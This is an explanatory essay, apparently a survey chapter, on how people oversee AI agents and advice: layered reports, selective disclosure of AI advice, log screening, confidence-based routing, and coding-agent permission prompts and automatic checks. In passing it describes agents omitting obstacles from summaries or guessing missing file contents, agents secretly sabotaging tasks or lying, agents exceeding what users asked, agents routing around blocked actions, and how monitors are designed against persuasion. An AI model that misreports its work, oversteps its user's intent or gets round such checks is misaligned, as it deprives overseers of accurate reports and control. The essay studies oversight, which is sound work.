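The method preserves the model's decision even if that decision is wrong. Suppose a model reads the whole log, fails to see why the missing backup matters and concludes that it is safe to switch. The summary "All records copied" leads to the same conclusion, so by this measure it loses nothing. The requirement to preserve the spread of predictions helps somewhat, because it gives a reason to include lines that support waiting. But if the model doesn't recognize that the missing backup matters, it won't treat that line as support for waiting.

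Reproducing a decision is also a narrow goal if a person is supposed to check it. The engineer may know something that isn't in the log, for example that the finance team closes its books that day. To combine this with the agent's findings, she needs the agent's reasons for waiting as well as its recommendation, just as the loan officer who had done an interview needed the probability behind the "yes".

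### A short top with detail below

A layered report has a few lines at the top and more detail for anyone who opens it, so that the writer doesn't have to choose between short and long. Information theorists have formalized the question of whether splitting a message this way wastes anything.

Suppose a sender first transmits a rough description with distortion D₁, using the minimum R(D₁) bits, and later adds a second message that reduces the distortion to D₂. Sending the description in two stages takes no extra bits if the total is R(D₂), the minimum for sending the better description all at once. Equitz and Cover (1991) proved in *Successive refinement of information* that this is possible exactly when some best rough description can be produced from some best detailed description alone. In Blackwell's terms, the rough description has to be a garbling of the detailed one.

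Yes-or-no answers meet this condition when the loss is the error rate. Over a long batch, a sender can first transmit the 0.19 bits per answer needed for a 25% error rate and later send another 0.34 bits per answer to reduce the rate to 10%. The total is the same as if the sender had aimed for 10% from the start.

The condition can fail for a single message when probabilities are reported in bands. Suppose the top line gives the half of the range that contains the probability. If the detail then gives the quarter, each message takes 1 bit, and the total of 2 bits is the same as for reporting the quarter at once. If the detail gives the third instead, the two messages take 1.92 bits in total, while reporting the third alone takes 1.58. The difference arises because the middle third straddles the halfway point, so when the probability is there, the top line contains information that can't be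 worked out from the detail.

The penalty for describing something in stages is usually modest. *All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) showed that, when the loss is squared error, each stage need waste no more than half a bit per value. For a written report, the wasted bits matter less than the condition for avoiding them, which gives an easy test of whether the layers fit together. Someone who reads only the detail should be able to write the summary at the top.

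A short report should follow from the detailed one. "All tests passed" doesn't if the detail reads "two tests skipped because a file was missing". An engineer who reads only the short report is misled, and one who also reads the detail has to correct her first impression. "Tests passed except two that couldn't run" is accurate and only a few words longer. Numbers should be consistent too. If the short report flags software updates with more than a 20% chance of a fault, the probability bands in the detailed report should have a boundary at 20%.

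### Giving the reader a reason to open the detail

The theory assumes that the reader receives the second message. In a layered report, she receives it only if she opens it, and she decides whether to open it after seeing only the top layer.

Suppose the detail takes $1.25 worth of time to read, and in one run out of a hundred it contains something that would save the engineer $100. Opening it saves her $1 on average, which is less than the reading time costs, so she rationally never opens it and gets no benefit from it. If the top of the report reliably includes a pointer, such as "one problem affects invoices, see below", whenever the detail contains something serious, she opens the detail once in a hundred runs. That costs about 1 cent per run and saves her about 99 cents per run, net of reading time.

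A pointer that appears on every report, such as a generic "see the log for details", would be worthless, because the chance of finding something serious would still be 1% each time. Frequent false alarms would cause the same problem more gradually.

The top of a report can also discourage people from looking further. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the diagram of the AI's reasoning opened fewer sources. A summary of an agent's work might have the same effect, particularly if it looks complete.

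The agent also writes the top of the report, so if it doesn't mention a missing file, it will probably leave out the pointer to it too, and the layered report will do no better than a short one. Ordinary software could write part of the top instead, by listing failed commands, missing files and skipped tests directly from the log. This would catch obstacles that the agent chose not to mention, but it would also list many harmless errors, since agents often fail at something and succeed on the next attempt. The software could list only errors that were still unresolved when the run ended. It can recognise some of these, such as a test that never ran, but it would struggle to detect that the agent had replaced a missing file with a guess at its contents, because every command after the guess may have succeeded.

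## Choosing which cases to show under a fixed budget

A person who screens hundreds of emails for fraud could get an AI's advice on every one, but reading it all would take time, and some of it would make her decisions worse. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides for each case whether to show a person the AI's advice. The person always makes the final decision, with or without the advice.

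### What advice is worth in one case

Let x be what the person can see anyway, such as the text of an email. Let r₀(x) be the probability that she gets the case wrong without the advice, and r₁(x) the probability that she gets it wrong with it. The conditional value of information is

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

This value can be negative because its definition uses the errors that real people make, and bad advice can lead someone to abandon a correct answer. For an ideal reader, Blackwell's theorem implies that it would never be negative.

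Suppose she has five emails to judge, and time to read the AI's advice on two of them.

| Email | AI's chance of being wrong | Her risk without advice | Her risk with advice | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% | 42% | −2 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 30% | 5 |
| C | 10% | 45% | 15% | 30 |
| D | 15% | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| E | 5% | 4% | 5% | −1 |

Without advice, she makes 1.54 errors on average. The best choice is showing her the advice on C and D, which cuts this to 1.12. The AI is least certain about email A, and its advice there does slight harm because its verdict is little better than a coin toss. Showing advice on the two emails the AI is least certain about, A and B, would leave her with 1.51 errors. Showing it on the two she finds hardest, C and A, would leave 1.26.

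### The price of attention

Her expected number of errors equals the number she would make with no advice, minus the total value of the cases the system shows. The number she would make with no advice is fixed, so the system should choose the cases with the highest total value.

The best policy is to show cases in descending order of value until either the budget or the positive values run out. If the AI showed one case and hid another with a larger value, swapping them would prevent more errors for the same amount of attention. If it showed a case with a negative value, hiding that case would also prevent errors.

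For a long stream of cases, this becomes a cut-off. If she can read advice on a share b of the cases, the system shows a case when VoI(x) is at least

λ = max(0, the value that a share b of cases exceed).

Giacchetta and colleagues prove this by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the value of showing each case, so that a case is worth showing only if its value is above λ. If λ is too low, more cases qualify than the budget allows, and if it is too high, part of the budget goes unused. The cut-off is the λ at which the qualifying cases just fill the budget. In the five-email example, any λ between 5 and 12 points selects C and D. With room for four emails instead of two, λ would fall to zero and the fourth place would stay empty, because only B, C and D have positive values.

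The cut-off also shows whether the budget is the right size. Suppose the cut-off is 5 points and each error costs $200. One more piece of advice would prevent 0.05 errors on average, which is worth $10. If reading it takes more than $10 of her time, she is reading too much. The rule assumes that all advice takes equally long to read. If it doesn't, the same argument implies ranking cases by value per minute.

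### Estimating an effect that nobody can observe

The value of showing advice is its causal effect on a person's error rate. The system can't observe this effect directly, because once a person has seen the advice on an email, nobody can find out what she would have decided without it. The system has to estimate the effect by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't.

Records of ordinary use can make helpful advice look harmful, because people may ask for it more often on hard cases. Suppose half of all emails are hard and the rest are easy. Advice cuts errors from 40% to 30% on hard emails and from 10% to 5% on easy ones. People ask for it on 80% of the hard emails and 20% of the easy ones. The error rate is then 25% on emails where they asked and 16% on emails where they didn't, so advice seems to add 9 points of error even though it helps with both kinds. A system trained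 on these raw totals would learn never to show advice.

Comparing emails of similar difficulty would remove the distortion, but only if the data include everything that influences whether people ask for advice. Assigning advice at random avoids this problem. The method also requires that each kind of case occurs both with and without advice, that the two groups of people come from the same population, and that each decision depends only on what the person sees for that case. Reviewers who tire as they get more requests would violate the last condition.

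For the emails, Giacchetta and colleagues used an earlier experiment that had randomly assigned 300 people to judge emails with or without a model's verdict. The image data came from two separate studies, so the researchers had to check that the participants were comparable. In one study, some people had seen a list of suggested labels that was useless because it contained all 16 possible answers. They were right 77.1% of the time, while people in the other study, who saw no list, were right 76.5% of the time on the same images. The similar accuracy is reassuring, though it can't prove that the groups were alike in every way that matters.

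The estimation method splits each risk by the true answer. For an email,

risk = P(fraud) × P(she misses a fraud) + P(legitimate) × P(she flags a legitimate email).

Suppose the advice makes people more suspicious, so that they miss 10% of frauds instead of 30% but wrongly flag 30% of legitimate emails instead of 10%. If an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the advice lowers their risk of misjudging it from 24% to 16%, so showing it is worth 8 points. If the chance of fraud is 20%, the advice raises that risk from 14% to 26%, so showing it is worth −12 points. A single overall error rate could hide this difference.

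The estimate is for an average member of the group. It could be quite wrong for someone with a particular talent for spotting fraud.

### How much harm wrong estimates can do

Let e be the typical size of the errors in the estimated values (their root mean square), and let b now be the share of cases that the system actually shows. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that, compared with never showing advice, the system can raise the person's error rate by at most

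√b × e − λb.

The first term is the possible damage from bad estimates, counting only the cases the system shows. The second is a safety margin, since every case shown has an estimated value of at least λ. Suppose the system shows a quarter of the cases, with a cut-off λ of 8 points and a typical estimation error of 10 points. The limit is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.03, or three extra errors per hundred cases. The typical error would have to be 4 points or less to guarantee no harm.

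The second bound compares the system with a perfect one that knows the true values. If the perfect system would show a share b*, the difference in error rates is at most

√(b* + b) × e.

With both shares at a quarter, that is about 0.07. This limit is often loose, because estimation errors matter only when they change which cases the system shows. Misjudging a value of 30 points as 20 does no harm if both numbers are above the cut-off.

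Nobody can calculate either limit exactly in practice, because e depends on the true values, but the formulas show that the risk is greatest when the budget is generous and the advice often does harm. The cut-off is then zero, so the system discloses every case whose value it wrongly estimates as positive.

### Results on emails and images

That is roughly what happened with the emails. The images were photographs blurred with heavy noise, each belonging to one of 16 categories. The advice was a prediction set of possible labels with 95% coverage.

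| | No advice | All advice | Best selective result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 79% right | 76% right | 81% right, budget 30% |
| Images | 77% right | 85% right | 86% right, budget 90% |

For emails, the advice did harm on average, but a minority of it helped. Accuracy peaked when the budget allowed advice on 30% of the emails. With larger budgets, the system also showed advice that it wrongly predicted would help, and accuracy fell to slightly below its level without advice. The system never showed advice on more than about 53% of the emails, however large the budget.

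A rival system that showed the most uncertain cases first did worse. Its accuracy on emails kept falling as the budget grew, because a measure of uncertainty doesn't indicate when advice would do harm. On images, where nearly all the advice helped, it caught up once the budget reached 80% and few cases were left to exclude.

The gains over the better simple policy are small. The improvement from 79% to 81% on the 200 test emails is about four emails, and the improvement from 85% to 86% on the 241 test images is two or three images. Giacchetta and colleagues averaged over five training runs but always used the same test cases, so their error bars don't include variation from the choice of test cases. There is stronger evidence that selecting by value beats selecting by uncertainty on emails, since the uncertainty-based system never did better than showing nothing.

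### How long a list should be

The coverage guarantee behind a prediction set also affected how accurately people classified the images. At 95% coverage, the lists averaged 1.64 labels, and two-thirds of them had just one. At 99% coverage, the average rose to 6.05 labels, and 387 of the 1,200 lists named all 16 categories. People who always saw the lists were right about 85.5% of the time at 95% coverage and 80.5% at 99%. The stronger guarantee made the lists less useful because so many of them ruled nothing out.

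At 99% coverage, selective disclosure was no better than showing everything. With no limit on the budget, the system showed on average 77 of the 85 test lists that named every category. It selected cases using only the image, not the length of the list. That makes sense when someone has to pay for the information, such as a biopsy result. When the AI's advice already exists, though, a simple check could discard lists that name every category.

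Lists that vary in length seem to have an advantage over fixed-length ones. According to Giacchetta and colleagues, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Prediction sets get longer on hard cases, so their length gives readers a hint about difficulty that a fixed-length list can't.

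### Advice that people didn't ask for

Giacchetta and colleagues then tested their policy on 545 new participants, about half on emails and half on images. Each person judged 20 items. Some decided when to request the AI's advice, up to a limit of 6 or 14 items. For the others, the policy decided under the same limits.

On images, people were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose for themselves, a statistically significant difference. On emails, the figures were about the same, at 82% and 83%.

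The policy's advantage on images may come partly from showing more advice rather than from choosing where to show it. With a limit of 14, the policy showed 14 lists, while people asked for 6 on average. With a limit of 6, they asked for 3.7. Participants had a reason to ask for fewer lists, because the researchers offered a bonus to the most accurate and broke ties in favour of those who had made fewer requests. A group that received the same number of lists on random images would have helped to separate the two explanations.

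People also chose different cases from the policy. With the lower limit, 40% of their requests on images were for items the policy would have picked, compared with about 30% if they had chosen at random. On emails, 31% matched, compared with 25% at random. Some of that mismatch may reflect good judgement, since a person knows which images she can't make out, while the policy is based only on what is typical.

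On emails, participants followed 85% of the advice the policy gave them, compared with 96% of the advice they requested. When advice was available on emails the policy had selected, it was right about 94% of the time, so ignoring it usually led to a mistake. If software had replaced people's answers with the AI's verdict whenever the policy showed it, accuracy would have been 85%. On images, people followed 91% of unrequested advice and 93% of requested advice, and the difference wasn't significant.

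Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value advice more when they have chosen it. A simpler explanation is that people ask for advice when they are unsure, which also makes them more willing to follow it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Participants who got unrequested advice on emails also rated the AI as less trustworthy (3.04 versus 3.32 on a 5-point scale).

When the policy withheld advice, participants read that the AI had determined they didn't need assistance. They may also have reasonably taken this to mean that the email was easy. The people whose decisions the system had learned from saw no such message, so its estimates of how people do without advice may not quite apply. Encouragingly, participants under the policy were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On emails, their confidence was 0.71 points higher (out of 7) when they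 were right than when they were wrong, compared with 0.43 points for participants who requested advice themselves.

### What an ideal reader could gain

A low or negative value could mean that the advice contains nothing new, or that people use it badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a measure that helps to separate these. It compares two ideal readers, both of whom know how often each piece of information goes with each outcome. One sees only the decisions D that people already make. The other also sees the new information V. With R for the best average payoff each could achieve,

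value of V = R(D and V) − R(D).

The reasoning is that information people already use will show up in their decisions, so only information missing from their decisions counts as new. Because both readers are ideal, this value can't be negative.

Suppose a person correctly judges whether an email is fraudulent 80% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time, half the emails are fraudulent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time, so an ideal reader of both verdicts always sides with the AI. That reader is right 90% of the time, which is 10 points better than the person alone but no better than the AI alone. If the AI reports probabilities instead, the person's verdict can improve the result by deciding cases where the AI is unsure.

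In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that people improved more when the AI had more of this complementary information. Their measure sets an upper limit on how much advice could help, while Giacchetta and colleagues' measures how much it does help real readers. If the first is high and the second is negative, the advice contains useful information that people aren't getting. It may then be worth trying better presentation or training before withholding the advice.

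### Cheap screening before scarce checks

Many reviewers face a different kind of limit. Software can scan thousands of agent logs, but a person can read only a few carefully. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, calculates how much the scanning can help. Let K be the number of records that software screens, B the number that someone checks, and p the share of records that are worth checking. The screening score provides J bits of information about whether a record is worth checking, and each useful check provides I bits about the question at hand. The total information gained is then roughly

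I × B × (p + c√(JK/B)),

where c is at most about 0.59. The expression in brackets is the share of checks that turn out to be useful. Random checking achieves p, and screening adds the rest.

Suppose 20% of logs are worth reading and a person can read 100. If she picks them at random, she finds 20 useful ones on average. If software first screens 1,000 logs with a very weak score (J = 0.001 bits), she could find up to 26. Screening 4,000 logs raises the limit to 32. Doubling the benefit of screening requires four times as many logs, but screening them may still take little compute.

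Whether the square-root growth continues depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, extremely high scores are so rare that the benefit soon grows very slowly. Screening 100,000 logs instead of 1,000 raises the average score of the top 100 only from about 1.8 to 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If a few logs score far above the rest, screening more logs continues to add substantial benefit. A reviewer should therefore check the distribution of scores before expanding the search.

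The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. It also implies that if the score contains no information about which records are worth checking, J is zero and no amount of screening helps.

### Sending cases to people by AI confidence

The easiest screening score to obtain is usually the AI's own confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether it can identify the questions that need human effort. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 1,886 questions on subjects from science to detecting deception by an AI, as did more than 420 people. Software then used the model's answer when the model's confidence was high and the majority human answer when it was low.

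On the test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination of people and AI was right 69.3% of the time. The difference is about four questions, and the study was far too small to establish a gain of this size. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy by almost 9 percentage points over the AI alone.

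AUROC, a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On three sets of questions about deception, such as whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged a task, the AUROC was about 0.50. On two of the three, humans and the AI also differed more than usual in which cases they got wrong. Human review could improve results on these safety tasks, but the AI's confidence didn't help identify which cases to review. These findings come from 306 questions and one small model, so they may not hold for stronger models.

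The value of sending a case to people is the AI's risk of error minus theirs, so even perfect knowledge of the AI's errors wouldn't be enough to choose which cases to send. The test included 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which the AI had especially low confidence. The AI got all 11 wrong, but so did the majority of the people. Sending those questions to people would have used up their time without correcting anything.

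*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) followed this up with stronger models, 416 raters and 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents and lies told by language models. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The two AI models' errors overlapped more with each other than either's did with the people's, so a second AI was a weak substitute for human review.

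The AI's confidence was more informative this time, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. These figures pool seven kinds of task, so part of the signal may come from lower confidence on the harder kinds. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source. But even when they picked the best selection rule for each after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers.

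One of their methods was similar to the value rule. It used both confidence scores to estimate separately how likely the human and the AI were to be right, then chose the answer more likely to be right. This didn't consistently beat taking the more confident answer. The threshold rule may be correct, but it requires estimates of the two risks, and confidence scores alone don't seem to be enough to estimate them.

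### When advice weakens the check

Showing people advice before asking for their judgement made them less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues gave some raters Sonnet's three best candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 20.6% of the time with this help, compared with 36.7% without it. On questions that Sonnet got right, the help raised committees' accuracy by 7.3 points. A second form of help, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect.

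These comparisons between groups don't cleanly isolate the effect of advice, but Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong.

How to calculate the value of showing advice depends on the person's role. Giacchetta and colleagues count the person's own errors, which is right when she makes the final decision. If her job is to catch the AI's mistakes, advice that makes her copy the AI can raise her accuracy while making her review of almost no use. The value should then be how much the advice reduces the errors that remain after her answer and the AI's are combined. For some cases, that would mean asking for her judgement before showing the advice.

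### Which part of the advice to show

Giacchetta and colleagues' method shows either all of the advice or none of it, whether the advice is a verdict, a list or a page of reasoning. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers benefited from quotations from sources but not from the AI's verdict, so advice that contains both could have a low value even though the quotations would help.

In principle, the threshold rule could treat each version of the advice as a separate option and show the one with the largest value, provided it was worth the reading time. But collecting the data would be difficult, because advice with five parts has 32 possible versions, including the empty one, and someone would have to observe people making decisions with each. Giacchetta and colleagues review work that limits the choice to a few options. For example, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose among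 no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and advice on request.

SHAP, a common technique for explaining AI predictions, shows how much each feature of a case contributed to the prediction. Guo, Wu and colleagues adapted it to show how much each feature contributed to the information that people's own decisions lack. In their experiment, showing both explanations reduced people's errors more than showing the standard one alone. The full prediction stays on the screen, so their method directs attention within the advice without shortening it.

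When the AI chooses the parts, it can miss the ones that matter. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and send people those it was least sure about. This helped with some tasks that divide naturally, such as looking up several facts, but failed completely on the deception tasks. Given a conversation in which an AI discussed gardening, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

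## Permission prompts in coding agents

In the most cautious common design, a coding agent shows the user each command and waits for a yes or no before running it. This is a form of escalation, in which an automated process asks a person for a decision. Every prompt takes the same amount of the user's attention, whether the command lists the files in a folder or deletes a database. Giacchetta and colleagues' system showed advice only where it was likely to help, but an agent that asks about everything isn't selective in this way.

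In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked. Sixteen let users limit in advance what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. None of these methods combined strong protection with a light burden on the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single request to reorganise some login code could set off dozens of prompts. "Always allow" buttons reduce the number of prompts, but they widen what the agent may do, and few products let users narrow it again.

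### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that they accepted 93%. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of the agent's plans for whole tasks, and rejected 39% of them.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. This setting is often called *YOLO mode*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of 290 user reports.

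The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. If one command in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The rise from 93% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved. Telling careful reviewers from careless ones requires showing them commands whose right answer is already known.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They stopped 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

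The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. Another 110 got past both. Using the check and then a tester on every command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. Testers stopped 5% of the commands that the check missed and 15% of those it caught, so the ones it missed were also harder for people to spot.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The group that reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference.

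Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it benefits commercially when customers leave the agent running longer. The testers also had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose own database is at risk would presumably read more carefully. But she would have to stop six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check, so the ranking could hold even if the result is well off.

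Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which is a more serious gap because a check that blocked every command would have stopped all the dangerous ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who do riskier work may prefer manual approval, and the sessions that get flagged may differ between the two modes.

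### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to a second model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the second model to approve an action. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders only those.

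In the March tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4% of them. The second pass also let through more of the dangerous actions. The full process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

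In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang, Li and Tian's argument that people will remain necessary because some of what a user wants appears nowhere in the instructions. A better model could still learn to ask when instructions are vague.

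Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it still recommended that users check changes to such infrastructure themselves. The results from the planted commands don't contradict this advice, because they show how people typically respond to a stream of prompts, not how well a careful reviewer can assess one.

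From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the built-in starting mode on every plan with version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

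A check like this could also select which commands need a prompt. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March error rates, the check would block about 8 of them along with 40 harmless ones. A user who reviewed only the blocked actions would answer 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. About two dangerous actions would run without review, but a user who reviewed all 10,000 and stopped dangerous ones at the testers' rate would miss between 8 and 9.

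### Plans against commands

The gap between the 39% rejection rate for plans and the 3% rate for commands doesn't measure attention directly. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. A command is usually a small step in work the user has already requested.

A user's answer to a plan is much harder to predict than their answer to a command, so it can give the agent more information. The answer to a plan is "no" 39% of the time and carries up to 0.96 bits, while the answer to a command is "no" 3% of the time and carries up to 0.19. By this measure, one plan is worth about five commands, but it loses that advantage if it takes more than five times as long to read as a command. Bits don't measure stakes, however, and refusing the right command once could matter more than improving a hundred plans.

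Spending attention on plans also makes practical sense because a user can compare a plan with what she had in mind, whereas judging a command may require technical detail that isn't on the screen. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code that file contains. It seems sensible to ask people about goals and scope, and to let software check most individual commands.

Approving a plan can't settle everything, because the agent learns new things as it works. The engineer moving customer records might approve a sound plan before anyone knows that the backup is missing. Some decisions therefore have to wait until the agent is about to do something with larger consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that works this way. Its agents can edit files in the user's project without a prompt, but they always ask before submitting a whole workflow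 to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If answering prompts makes people less careful, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of the actions as needing either a person's approval or a block. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score, and the simulated system escalated every action that scored above a threshold.

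The reviewer in the simulation is perfect at first and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the probability that she stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, her reliability stays at 1 for the first 25 reviews, falls by 0.02 with each further one, and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can get through because the system never asks about them or because the reviewer is too tired to stop them. Lowering the threshold for asking reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second.

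| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing harmless actions uses up attention that a reviewer needs for dangerous ones. Suppose the system escalates 80 actions in random order, half of them dangerous, to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. Her average reliability over the 80 reviews is 64.5%, so she stops about 26 of the 40 dangerous actions. If the system adds 20 harmless actions to the queue, her average reliability falls to 55.6% and she stops only about 22.

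Asking about an action that might be dangerous can increase the expected number of misses, because each extra question makes the user's answers to the others less reliable. In this example, adding one more action to the 80 reduces the expected number of misses only if its chance of being dangerous is above about 34%. Advice under a fixed budget also has a cut-off for what to show, but that cut-off comes from the budget.

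These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. Turan says the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption and isn't a finding about real people. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

The planted commands suggest that the model greatly overestimates fresh reviewers, who stopped 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 100% in the model. The relative decline is similar, at about 70% for the actual reviewers (from 17% to 5%) and 80% in the model. Two data points can't establish the shape of the decline, which could have been steady or a sudden drop after 30 prompts.

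### Would fewer prompts help real people?

Some developers say they have become less careful with permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

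About 77% also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they looked harder at unexpected ones. These are self-reports, and the planted commands suggest that people read carefully less often than they think.

An experiment outside software development found no sign that reducing the number of prompts was enough to make people block more overreaching actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to review every action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and left people to review the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 54% of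 the seven. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reducing prompts in a session with hundreds.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could have decided in advance with "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, they blocked only 40% of the seven overreaching actions. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have welcomed it.

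Software that learns from past approvals could turn careless answers into a permanent rule. A user may approve the same kind of command twenty times because she is tired or in a hurry, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating such approvals as a stable preference.

### When to interrupt

A prompt is worth its interruption only if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the value of the time it takes. The expected loss it prevents is

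chance of danger × chance that the user stops it × size of the loss.

Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and running it would lose $5,000. If users stop 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, each prompt prevents an average loss of 85 cents. If they stop 5% after 50 prompts, each prompt prevents an average loss of 25 cents. Reading a prompt for 16 seconds takes 40 cents of the user's time, at $90 an hour, so the prompt is worth showing early in the session but not after 50 others. This doesn't count the time it takes to get back to work.

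Timing matters too, because a person who is reading one message can't take in another. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, studied this with a simulated operator who watches four drones. A precise alert such as "Drone 4 battery level is low" occupies her for three time steps, a vaguer one for fewer, and a beep for only one. After each message, her belief about each part of the system changes to

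new belief = a × truth + (1 − a) × old belief,

where a, between 0 and 1, is the attention that the message draws to that part. If she is already expecting trouble with the battery, a beep may be enough to direct her attention there, which leaves time for a precise alert about something she doesn't expect.

Das and colleagues' planner compared whole sequences of messages over seven time steps and chose the one that would keep the operator best informed about critical problems. In 800 simulated trials, it did better than methods that chose the best message one at a time or ignored what the operator already knew. The advantage was greatest when many problems arose close together. The study had no human participants, and the planner had access to the operator's beliefs and all future events, which no real system would have.

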